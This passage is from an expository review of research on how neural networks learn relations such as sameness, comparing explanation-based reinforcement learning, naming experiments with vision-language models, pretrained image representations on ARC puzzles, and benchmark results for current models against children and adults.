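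The American three-year-olds probably still had the concept of sameness but had learned to expect individual objects to matter, perhaps because American adults name and talk about objects so much. This supports a role for culture, but an unusual one, since experience seems to have made relational matching harder for a time. The comparison cannot isolate language from other differences between the two groups, such as how parents play with their children or what preschools teach.

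### What carries over to machines

Animals show that a learner can be sensitive to sameness without language. Vision transformers pretrained without captions suggest the same, since Lepori and colleagues found that they could learn both the same-different task and a form of relational match-to-sample. The animals are less informative about whether a network needs built-in structure. A day-old duckling cannot have learned from thousands of examples, so much of what it needs must be innate. But what is innate might be a mechanism for comparing things, or it might just be a good way of representing shapes and colours, and a network could get such a representation from pretraining.

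The token experiments suggest that comparing relations becomes easy once something has turned each relation into a single item. Geiger and colleagues' simulations support this, since the network that compared its own two judgements learned without words and from far fewer examples than an ordinary network. The heart-shaped token may have helped the chimpanzees in a similar way. Geiger and colleagues' ordinary network eventually succeeded without outside help, although Thompson, Rattermann and Oden had cited an argument in 2001 that standard neural networks would fail on such tasks unless something outside the network simplified the problem.

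Kroupin and Carey's work is a reason not to treat a network's failure as proof that it cannot compare. Like the four-year-olds, a network may represent the relation but base its answer on something else. Tartaglini and colleagues saw a version of this in a transformer that ranked most pairs correctly but had its threshold for "same" in the wrong place. As with the children, researchers could briefly train a network to match by size or number and check whether its relational matching improves. The result would be harder to interpret than with children, because even brief training can change what a network represents as well as what it bases its answers on.

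The experiments with words carry over least to networks. A child who hears "truffet" already assumes that things with the same name are alike, and has had two or more years of seeing and handling objects. A network starts training with neither, and a caption is only another pattern for it to predict. Words might still help a network by giving it one label for many pairs that look nothing like each other. Testing this requires an experiment that adds words to a network's training and keeps everything else the same.

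## Adding language to a network's training

To find out whether words help a network judge relations, researchers can train the same network with and without them. Comparing CLIP with ImageNet pretraining doesn't settle the matter, because captions are not the only difference between them. Later experiments control the comparison better, but they don't all add the same thing. "Language" can mean at least three things here:

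- A label is a word for an item or a property, such as "star" or "red".
- An explanation links a particular case to the rule behind it, as in "this is correct because no other object is striped".
- Language is a medium for reasoning when a model writes out intermediate steps and uses them to reach its answer.

A network could benefit from one of these and not from the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for all three.

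### Symbols as conventions

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) argue for a broader version of the language proposal, in which networks need to take part in human culture. Three of the five researchers helped design the relation network in 2017, but here they argue for giving networks the right experience rather than built-in machinery.

They use "symbol" in the sense of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol is something that stands for something else to someone, purely by agreement. A flag, for example, represents a particular country only because people treat it that way. They do not mean an internal code of the kind that researchers have found in Llama3-70B.

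If meaning depends on agreement, then using symbols is a behaviour that people and machines can be better or worse at. Santoro and colleagues list several of the abilities involved, including picking up existing conventions, inventing new ones, changing old ones that are no longer useful, and explaining the reasoning behind a step. In 2021 they judged that language models were good at picking up conventions but showed little sign of inventing or changing them in pursuit of a goal.

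They expect the other abilities to come from training on large records of human behaviour, combined with feedback from people. In one project they describe, agents learned from more than 600,000 episodes in which one person set another a task in a virtual playroom. The agents learned to follow requests containing words such as "it" and "that", whose meaning depends on the situation.

Two kinds of result would count against this position. The first would be a system with built-in symbolic machinery that used symbols fluently without such experience, or that learned far more than an ordinary network from the same experience. Santoro and colleagues accept a test of this sort, writing that anyone who considers a particular computation essential should show that systems with it behave better on rich tasks. The second would be a network that had learned from vast amounts of human behaviour and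 feedback but could still only follow conventions that others had set. That would be harder to establish, because the position's defenders have not specified how much experience is enough and could always ask for more.

The results from ducklings and from vision transformers trained without captions do not refute the position, because the position is about symbols, not sameness. They also do not settle whether human descriptions make relations easier to learn.

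### Finding the odd one out

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a network (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards for its actions. The agent was in a room with four objects and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and 0 for any other choice. One object was unique in one property, while the other properties gave no unique object. A room might contain these four:

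| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purple | triangle | striped | corner |
| 2 | green | triangle | solid | centre |
| 3 | purple | square | striped | centre |
| 4 | purple | square | solid | corner |

The second object is correct because it is the only green one. An agent that looked at only the first three could not tell which was correct, because the first would seem to be the only one in a corner, the second the only green or solid one, and the third the only square. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects on every property.

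Lampinen and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of the task, which the agent saw from above, and a three-dimensional one, which it saw from its own position in the room. In the three-dimensional version, the objects varied in size instead of shape, and the agent often had to remember other objects to compare them with one in view.

Some agents also had to produce sentences during training. When the agent was next to an object, the correct sentence described it, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. Lampinen and colleagues call this description a property explanation, though in the terms used here it is a set of labels. After the agent had chosen an object, the correct sentence gave the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". A program wrote these sentences. The agent had to predict them but never received them as input, so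 it did not need them in the test.

In a harder task, only one property determined the reward in each episode, and the agent had to find out which by experiment. In each of the first three trials, it could change the colour, shape or texture of one object, pick up an object that was now unique, and see whether it got a reward. In the fourth trial, a different object was unique in each property, and the right choice earned ten times the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

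| Task | With explanations | Reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, two dimensions | 91.3 | 61.9 |
| Odd one out, three dimensions | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Experiments, easy version | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Experiments, hard version | 90.5 | 24.6 |

Agents trained on reward alone learned almost nothing in three of the four tasks, scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing among four objects. In the two-dimensional environment, agents trained without explanations learned to solve the rooms where position mattered and some of the rooms where colour mattered, but they did not learn to use shape or texture.

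The failure depended on which properties could be relevant. When only position and colour could be, agents without explanations learned as fast as the others. When only shape and texture could be, they made some progress, although they had made none on those properties when the easier ones could also be relevant. In that mixed setting, they seem to have learned only a partial solution that earned a fair amount of reward. Lampinen and colleagues add that most of their tasks could probably be learned from reward with enough data or more elaborate methods.

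### What the controls rule out

Agents that produce sentences get more information during training, which alone might explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in several ways, mostly in the two-dimensional room. Training the agent to reconstruct the whole image gave it far more information at every step, but the agents that scored 61.9% had already had this training. Sentences picked at random from all possible ones did not help either, so the benefit did not come from producing words alone.

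Agents trained with sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what they were doing learned the basic task much more slowly and did not learn the experiments at all. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help either. In another control, agents spent half their episodes learning the properties directly, by fetching an object that matched a word such as "red". This did not noticeably speed up their learning of the odd-one-out task. Some of these controls had only two or three training runs, but the main differences are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

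How much labels and explanations each helped depended on the task. In two dimensions, either was enough by itself, though agents learned faster with both. In three dimensions, labels alone worked about as well as the two together, perhaps because they helped the agent remember what it had seen. In the hard experiments, agents learned nothing from labels alone. They needed explanations of why a choice had succeeded or failed, because the labels did not identify which property counted.

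The experiments lacked a control in which agents received the same information in a form other than words. The agents had no earlier knowledge of language, so "red" was to them one of 1,000 arbitrary tokens, and replacing every word with a code number would not have changed the learning problem. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions in some other form could probably have the same effect. Their results therefore support the value of being told what matters by someone who already understands the task. That fits the idea that relational skill is passed on through culture, but it does not show that the teaching has to be in language.

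### Cues that always occur together

In another experiment, the correct object during training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn the reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the one with the unique shape 24.2% and the one with the unique texture 15.4%. Other agents were trained to produce sentences that mentioned only one property. They chose the object that was unique in that property in 95.5% of the tests for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture.

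All the agents had earned their rewards in the same way, and the explanations never affected the reward. But what the agents had learned to describe determined how they acted when the cues no longer coincided. In effect, the explanations supplied an inductive bias that the reward did not.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents without trial and error, only to imitate an expert's recorded actions. These agents, too, followed whichever property their explanations had mentioned.

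### Why predicting an explanation could change the network

The agent's choice of action and its sentences both come from the same internal state, which summarises what it has seen so far. Training adjusts the network to reduce a combined error:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{words}}, \qquad L_{\text{words}} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the shared internal state, $w_t$ is the correct word at position $t$ in the sentence, $p$ is the probability the network gives to that word, and $\lambda$ sets how much the words count. Lampinen and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of about 0.03 for the basic tasks.

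Suppose the agent is next to a triangle. There are eleven possible shapes, so an agent that cannot recognise them might give each shape word a probability of 1/11. The error for "triangle", using natural logarithms, is then 2.4. If the probability of "triangle" rises to 1/2, the error falls to 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it is 0. The network can only keep the error low reliably if $h$ contains the object's shape. For it to predict "uniquely striped", $h$ must contain the result of comparing all four objects. Once that information is in $h$, the part of the network that chooses actions can use it too.

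The reward is much less informative than the word error. It arrives once, after many steps, and a reward of 0 does not identify the right object or the property the agent should have compared. The word error gives a direction for improvement at every sentence, even while the agent is still choosing badly. Consistent with this account, the agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the task.

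The account also explains why giving the network explanations as input did not help. A network that receives the word "striped" does not need to work out the texture from the picture, and if it also has to produce the word, it can copy it from the input.

None of this is peculiar to words. The extra training goals that Lepori and colleagues gave their vision transformers had a similar effect.

Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this change inside their agents. They trained agents on 60 tasks in a simple grid world and had them also predict a description of their own situation, including their position, goal, next step and what they were carrying. Simple classifiers could read more and more easily from an agent's internal state whether the target was in view, but only if the agent was trained to make these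 predictions.

The descriptions improved performance on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on about 40% of the hard ones. They made no difference on the easiest tasks, which agents solved with or without them, or on the hardest, which no agents solved. The content of the descriptions also mattered. On one medium task, agents that predicted only their position and last action did well, while those that predicted only the goal and the next step did badly.

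The descriptions in this study were also barely linguistic. Each followed a fixed template of 90 tokens, only 24 of which ever varied. They included the goal and the next step, which the agents otherwise had to discover.

### Names for unfamiliar shapes

Those agents learned their words from scratch. A vision-language model has already learned thousands of names, so researchers can test whether having a name for a thing helps the model compare it with others. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such models two pictures, one containing a marked item and the other containing four candidates labelled A to D. The model had to choose the candidate that matched the marked item, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

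In one version, the items were either ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles. The models answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. In a separate measure that didn't use the models' answers, the researchers compared the models' internal codes for the marked item and the four candidates, and counted the most similar candidate as the choice. The table gives the percentage correct. The figures in the last column are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best.

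| Model | Items | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Internal codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | common shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | common shapes | 72.7 | 91.8 | 98.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | squiggles | 40.2 | 42.9 | 89.3 |

The models' internal codes thus contained enough information to match most of the squiggles, but the models often failed to use it. Shahgir and colleagues think the models turn each item into a word and then match the words, so they lack a good method when no word exists.

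The pattern was similar for faces and object parts. When answering immediately, Qwen3VL-8B correctly matched the faces of celebrities it could name in 83.9% of cases and unknown faces in 65.7%. In photographs, it correctly matched parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, in 53.8% of cases, and parts without familiar names, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame, in 40.3%.

The researchers also translated the models' internal states into the nearest word, layer by layer. In Gemma3-12B, the states for part of a star translated first to unrelated words, then to "triangle" and "pointed", then to "star" and finally to "five". A state for part of one squiggle translated to "legs".

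This does not yet show that the names make the difference, because a star and a circle look much less alike than two squiggles do. Even the comparison of internal codes was less accurate for squiggles. To test the effect of names, Shahgir and colleagues taught two models names for the squiggles. The lessons included naming a shape, confirming its name, and choosing which of two shapes in a picture had a given name, but none required matching shapes across two pictures. Each model learned one of three sets of names: ordinary nouns such as "cup" and "anchor", people's names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The researchers then repeated the matching test.

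| Model | No names | Random strings | People's names | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 29.0 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 30.5 | 65.1 | 41.0 | 50.5 |

Every kind of name raised the scores, but the best kind differed between the two models. The ordinary nouns were one token long and the random strings were nearly five, which may have made the strings harder for Qwen3VL-2B to use. This difference in length doesn't explain why Gemma3-4B did best with the random strings.

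After learning ordinary nouns, Qwen3VL-2B sometimes wrote that the marked shape was a stack of bricks, that candidate D was too, and that D was therefore the answer. This is good evidence that the model used the names when it reasoned in writing. It is less clear whether the names explain the scores in the table, which are for immediate answers. The original model already had names for stars and circles, but when it answered immediately it matched those shapes only 54.1% of the time, compared with the 86.0% it later reached on squiggles. The training must therefore have done more than teach the model names for shapes.

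Practice, rather than the names themselves, may explain the improvement. The model saw the same squiggles many times while it learned their names, and comparing its internal codes also worked better afterwards. Researchers could test this by giving another copy of the model as much practice with the same squiggles but no names. The experiments with token-trained chimpanzees lacked a similar control.

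### Training on the comparison itself

Names help only with shapes that have them. Shahgir and colleagues also trained the two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of pictures of squiggles, and tested them on new squiggles. Both models scored 98.7%. Their scores fell gradually as the squiggles became more complex, to 61.4% and 63.2% on the most complex ones.

The skill also carried over to mazes, whose straight lines and right angles look nothing like squiggles. On mazes of moderate size, Qwen3VL-2B rose from 34.2% to 99.4% and Gemma3-4B from 37.3% to 99.1%. The models had no names for these mazes, so they must have compared their appearance. Qwen3VL-2B improved less on unknown faces, from 41.1% to 60.4%, and only a little on unnamed parts of objects, from 32.4% to 38.1%.

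Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient but not necessary for good matching. The maze test is good evidence that names aren't necessary, because it is demanding and out-of-distribution. The claim that names are sufficient is too strong for Gemma3-4B, which reached only 41% to 65% with them. It is also unproven for Qwen3VL-2B, because no one has yet separated the effect of the names from the effect of the practice.

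The experiment supports the training proposal more than the language proposal. A thousand examples of the right kind taught an existing model to compare shapes it had no words for. But both models had already learned from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, so the result doesn't show what they could have learned without language.

### When written reasoning helps and when it hurts

Instructing Qwen3VL-2B to write out its reasoning raised its score on common shapes from 54.1% to 97.3%, apparently because the model could then name each shape before choosing. On squiggles, the same instruction lowered the score of the larger Qwen3VL-8B from 57.1% to 37.7%. A written comparison is limited by how well the model describes the shapes. In one example, Qwen3VL-2B described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top, decided that only candidate B had one too, and chose wrongly.

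The effect of written reasoning does not depend only on whether a name exists. Written reasoning raised Qwen3VL-8B's score on unnamed parts of objects from 40.3% to 47.9%, perhaps because a rough description such as "near the rear window" can rule out some candidates. It lowered Qwen3VL-2B's score on celebrities from 77.1% to 59.2%, although the model could name them.

Reasoning in words can help more when the problem is already in words. In their 2023 study, Lampinen and colleagues turned the odd-one-out experiments into text for Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the property that counted was always one of two, such as colour or shape. In the test, it was the third. The model chose correctly only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and it then wrote its own in the test.

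Here the network's weights stayed fixed, so the explanations must have helped it use something it had already learned, much as a few practice trials helped Kroupin and Carey's four-year-olds. The researchers had chosen examples that worked well on the first two properties, so a less careful prompt might not have been enough.

### Relational structure in networks trained only on pictures

Vision transformers trained without captions can learn same-different judgements, but only after further training on the task. A stricter question is whether training on images alone gives a network any relational structure before this further training. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) examined DINOv3 and MAE, two image networks trained without language, and left their weights unchanged.

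They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area or to crop the picture to its largest object. For each puzzle, Haim and McNamee calculated what they call an intuition vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[E(y_i) - E(x_i)\big]$$

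Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the grids before and after the change in example $i$, $E$ gives the network's embedding of a grid, and $K$ is the number of examples. For example, if a grid's embedding goes from (2, 1) to (5, 1), the difference is (3, 0). Adding this to a new grid's embedding at (1, 4) gives (4, 4), and the answer's embedding should lie near that point.

To check whether these differences reflect the rule, Haim and McNamee took 500 pairs of grids for each of 794 puzzles. They assigned each pair to the puzzle whose average difference was closest to the pair's difference. The assignments were correct 87.2% of the time with DINOv3 and 86.9% with MAE, compared with 0.13% for guessing. Accuracy was 38.3% with an untrained network of the same design as DINOv3 and 43.9% with raw pixels.

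The high score for pixels shows that many puzzles are recognisable from crude features, such as which colours appear. When the researchers recoloured every pair at random, so that colour could not help identify the puzzle, the two trained networks still scored between 75.5% and 77.5%. They also kept most of their accuracy on rotated and reflected grids.

The vectors also helped find answers. On 400 ARC puzzles, adding the vector to the new grid and taking the nearest of 1,782 candidate answers was right just over 60% of the time, about twice as often as without the vector. The researchers then trained a separate network to draw the answer from the new grid and the vector. It solved 10.8% of 120 unfamiliar puzzles, and 47.1% after brief extra training on each puzzle's examples. When given the vector from a different puzzle, it changed the grid in the wrong way and got fewer cells right than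 if it had left the grid alone. This causal intervention shows that the drawing network relied on what the vector contained.

Training on pictures alone had therefore given these networks some information about how one picture relates to another. It is uncertain how abstract that information is. Recognising that two changes belong to the same puzzle does not require understanding the rule, and none of the tests specifically measured sameness. On Bongard problems, where the solver must find what one set of pictures has in common and another set lacks, DINOv3 scored 64.2% with drawings and 58.2% with photographs, against 50% for guessing. On a harder set of ARC puzzles, the drawing network solved only 4.4%.

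Adding language to a picture-based network of this kind has so far made little difference. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (Ye, Wang and Wang, 2026) started from a small vision transformer that solved 49.75% of 400 ARC puzzles without language. It added a training goal that pulled the network's representation of each training puzzle towards the CLIP embedding of a written description of the rule. The score rose to 50.62%, or three or four more puzzles. The gain appeared in all three training runs, but when allowed two attempts at each puzzle, the network scored slightly lower than it had without language.

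The descriptions helped only after a language model had condensed each one into a short statement of the rule. Volunteers had written the originals, which were often longer than CLIP's input limit. With the originals cut off at that limit, the network solved only 47.75% of the puzzles, two percentage points fewer than with no descriptions. Ye and colleagues did not try pairing puzzles with the wrong descriptions, as Lampinen and colleagues had done with explanations, so even the small gain may not come from the content of the descriptions.

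## Tests of current language and vision-language models

Current commercial models combine all three proposed remedies, because they use attention and are trained on vast, varied data, much of it language. Testing a finished model can show how well the combination works, but not how much each remedy contributes.

### A choice between objects and relations

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on a form of relational match-to-sample in which matching by appearance and matching by relation lead to different choices.

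In one trial, the model receives four pictures. The first shows three blue circles (small, large, small), and the second shows three red triangles in the same order of sizes. Both are labeled "XXX" in the prompt, and the model must choose which of the other two pictures is also an XXX. Image A, the relational match, shows three green squares, again small, large, small. Image B, the object match, shows a blue circle and red triangles like those in the first two pictures, but their sizes break the pattern.

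The full set has 729 trials. Colour and size each follow one of five patterns (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB or ABC), which makes 25 combinations. The researchers ran every trial twice, swapping the order of the two answer pictures the second time. A model that always answered "Image A" would therefore choose the relational match half the time.

Neither choice is objectively correct, because the prompt doesn't define an XXX and a picture of the same objects is a reasonable guess. Minegishi and colleagues therefore measure a preference, the share of trials in which the model chooses the relational match. In a similar test by Kroupin and Carey, adults chose the relational match only about half the time. A model that prefers objects may still be able to recognise the relation.

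The table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models chose the relational match. The prompt for a direct answer forbade any reasoning, while the prompt for written reasoning, also called chain of thought, told the model to think step by step. The number before "B" in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
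| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

When they answered directly, GPT-5.4 always chose the relation, but GPT-5.4-mini, from the same company, chose the object about two-thirds of the time. Both of the weaker commercial models chose the relation more often when they reasoned in writing before answering.

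A commercial model may reason before it answers even when the prompt forbids visible reasoning. This isn't a concern for the open models, because the researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the network's next-token output. Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3-38B still made the relational choice on every trial, so a model can make that choice without writing anything first.

The sample and the relational match each used a single shape, while the object match mixed shapes, so a model could have ignored the pattern and chosen the picture with only one kind of shape. Minegishi and colleagues rebuilt the object matches with a single shape and retested six models, whose results changed by less than two percentage points. All six had strongly favoured the relation to begin with, so the retest provides little evidence about the weaker models.

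The strongest models did not always choose the relational match when the relation depended on the number of shapes. In one trial, the samples show three red squares and three blue triangles. The relational match shows three green circles, and the object match shows five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match 99.0% of the time when answering directly, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. The perfect scores in the main test thus depended partly on its simple patterns. The lower scores here could come from miscounting or from a stronger preference for familiar objects, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

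### Model size, number of objects and visual noise

Larger models generally chose the relation more often. In the Gemma family, the share of relational choices rose with each increase in model size, from 26% to 100%. Minegishi and colleagues compare this with children's shift from matching objects to matching relations. The comparison is loose, because the smallest Qwen and InternVL models had no clear preference for either. The two smallest versions of InternVL3 had no preference, the 8B version preferred objects, and the 38B version preferred relations.

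Relational choices also became more common when each picture contained more objects. As the number of objects rose from 2 to 20, the share of relational choices increased from 53% to 80% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 10% to 83% in InternVL3-14B. Minegishi and colleagues think a pattern becomes more noticeable when more objects take part in it, while each object matters less. Judging how varied the items are, as pigeons and macaques do with large displays, could help a model on some of these trials, but it can't distinguish AAB from ABB, since both contain two matching items and one different one.

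To test the effect of visual noise, the researchers made small random changes to each object's colour and size. At the strongest setting, Gemma-4-26B still chose the relation about 92% of the time, but the smaller Gemma-4-E4B fell from about 75% to 50%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because strong colour noise made it unclear whether an object was green or yellow. A separate test with Gemma-4-E4B avoided this problem by varying only size and keeping every object within its category. The share of relational choices still fell, from 78% to 69%.

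Small differences within a category can therefore weaken the relational choice. In the simplest account of a system with variables, the exact number of pixels does not matter once two objects both count as "small". The smaller Gemma model does not quite fit this account, although the noise may have interfered with how it recognised the sizes rather than how it compared them.

### An object stage and a relational stage

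Minegishi and colleagues next measured how similar the internal codes for the four pictures were at each layer of the open models. If the codes for the two samples were closer to the code for the object match, the layer was grouping the pictures by object; if they were closer to the code for the relational match, it was grouping them by pattern.

In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the early layers grouped the pictures by object and the later ones by pattern. The change happened about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. Minegishi and colleagues describe this as competition between an early object circuit and a late relational circuit. Lepori and colleagues had found a similar order in vision transformers.

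These similarities do not fully predict the models' choices. Qwen3.5-0.8B's internal representations grouped the pictures by object at every layer, so it should have favored object matches, but it chose each kind of match equally often.

The researchers used patching to find which attention heads affected the choice. They ran Gemma-4-26B on a trial with the relational match as Image A, then replaced one head's activity with that from a run in which the relational match was Image B. Most heads had almost no effect. One head in layer 28 of 30 pushed the answer strongly towards the relation, and one in layer 12 pushed it towards the objects. In each of five other models, the strongest relational head was in the second half of the network.

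They then switched off the most important relational heads in Gemma-4-26B and repeated 30 difficult trials, each in both orders. The table shows the percentage of relational choices.

| Heads switched off | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| The three strongest relational heads | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Without the three heads, the model's accuracy fell to chance when it answered directly but returned to 100% when it reasoned in writing. General damage to the network therefore probably did not cause the drop, since the model could still recognise the shapes, describe their pattern and choose the matching picture.

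It is less certain that these heads compare the patterns. The patch changed which of the two pictures was the relational match, so it would also identify a head that only passed the result, "Image A" or "Image B", to the output. A head two layers from the end could well do this. If so, the model could still succeed without that head when it reasons in writing, because it could copy the answer from its own text.

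Results on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles, suggest that the three heads do more than choose between "A" and "B". Switching them off lowered Gemma-4-26B's accuracy more than switching off three random heads did, and a similar test on Gemma-4-31B had the same outcome. The answers were whole grids, so a head that only chose between the two letters would not have mattered. But Minegishi and colleagues counted correct cells instead of solved puzzles, and heads near the output may matter more than random ones for any long answer.

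### Language as a second route

The experiment with the three heads is good evidence that models can use language to compare relations. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the first sample had three red circles in a row and the second had three blue triangles in a row, concluded that both had three identical shapes, and chose the relational match. Once the pictures are in words, the model can compare the descriptions instead of the images. The symbol-like attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in language models might make this comparison, but nobody has traced the process in Gemma.

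Writing gives the model a second way to solve the task, but the intact model doesn't need it, because it also reached 100% without writing. This method also depends on whether the model can describe what it sees. Every colour, size and shape in these trials has a common name, but Shahgir and colleagues' naming experiments used squiggles that did not, and written reasoning made Qwen3VL-8B worse at matching them.

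Writing may also change what a model looks for. Claude Haiku 4.5's rise from 42.5% to 99.9% could mean that it became better at finding the pattern, or that it found the pattern both times but treated it as the meaning of "XXX" only after writing about what the samples had in common. The scores cannot separate these explanations because the task measures a preference. A version that asked directly for the picture with the same pattern would help, because the object match would then be a wrong answer.

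### Same object or different object

Photographs raise another difficulty, because two pictures of the same thing are seldom identical. In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built a training set called TWIN to teach vision-language models to handle this. Its 561,000 questions each ask whether two photographs show the same physical object. The photographs in a "same" pair may differ in viewpoint, lighting and background. Many "different" pairs show very similar objects, such as two white vases with slightly different shapes.

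The researchers trained two small models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote an explanation and an answer, and was rewarded only if the answer was correct. The training did not specify which details to compare. The table shows percentage accuracy on new pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and for GPT-4o, which did not have this training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs of photographs | Qwen before | Qwen after | GPT-4o |
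|---|---|---|---|
| New household objects | 70.4 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Other retail products | 54.5 | 79.9 | 95.0 |
| Animals and plants | 74.4 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Birds | 84.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Works of art | 81.6 | 85.4 | 86.3 |
| Landmarks | 79.5 | 80.8 | 87.3 |

This supports the training proposal, because the architecture stayed the same and the improvement extended to birds, plants and animals, which were not in the training set. The model also got better at counting how many of three pictures matched a fourth, which it had not been trained to do. Its accuracy on this task with household objects rose from 29.8% to 45.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The smaller InternVL3.5-1B improved much less, from an average of 51.3% to 54.2% over all the tests.

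The training may have taught the model which differences matter rather than how to compare. To judge whether two photographs show the same vase, a network has to ignore changes in lighting but detect a change in the curve of the vase's neck. For the birds, "same" meant the same species, so the model had to ignore differences between individuals. Part of the improvement could also come from correcting a poorly set threshold for "same", the problem Tartaglini and colleagues found in their transformer.

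*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 388 visual questions that require little language or knowledge. Sixteen adults answered 94.1% correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On a 20-question version, Gemini was about 20 percentage points behind six-year-olds, and most of the models did worse than three-year-olds. The children all came from one school.

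Three of the 22 types of question are close to the same-different task. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Find the different | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Count the same patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |

Gemini did worse at finding identical items, but the first two rows each have fewer than 20 questions, so a few answers can change the scores a lot. A model can also fail while searching a crowded picture, before it compares any items.

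Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to language. They argue that people compare two outlines directly, while the models first turn the outlines into words and lose the exact curves. This explanation is consistent with the naming experiments, but other results in the study fit it less well. A version of Qwen3VL-235B that reasons in writing scored 22.2%, slightly above the 19.5% of the version that does not. When the researchers had image generators mark the answers on the picture instead of writing them, the best generator found the identical items only 3.3% of the time. The questions differed somewhat between the two tests, but answering in pictures did not remove the difficulty.

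### Puzzles with drawings and photographs

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) includes models released up to July 2026. Its 1,391 puzzles resemble those in intelligence tests and come in two forms, abstract drawings and natural images. In the odd-one-out puzzles, for example, the model must find the item that breaks a rule the others follow. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the average is over five types of puzzle.

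| | Drawings, average | Drawings, odd one out | Natural images, average | Natural images, odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 79.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 76.6 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3 | 30.2 | 78.2 | 96.0 |
| 17 older or smaller models | 26.8 | 25.5 | 41.3 | 44.3 |
| People | 90.3 | 91.7 | 97.7 | 98.3 |

The newest models did far better than the rest but still worse than people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had made the relational choice on every main trial in Minegishi and colleagues' study, yet it solved fewer than a third of the odd-one-out puzzles with drawings. It solved nearly all of those with natural images. It can evidently find an odd one out, so it may have trouble with interpreting the drawings or with the particular rules they follow. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the two sets contain different puzzles.

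For 209 of the puzzles with natural images, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked each model to describe the pictures before solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each described about 85% of the puzzles correctly. When their descriptions were correct, they still got 9% and 12% of the answers wrong, respectively. Some of their mistakes therefore come from working out the rule or applying it, rather than from misreading the pictures.

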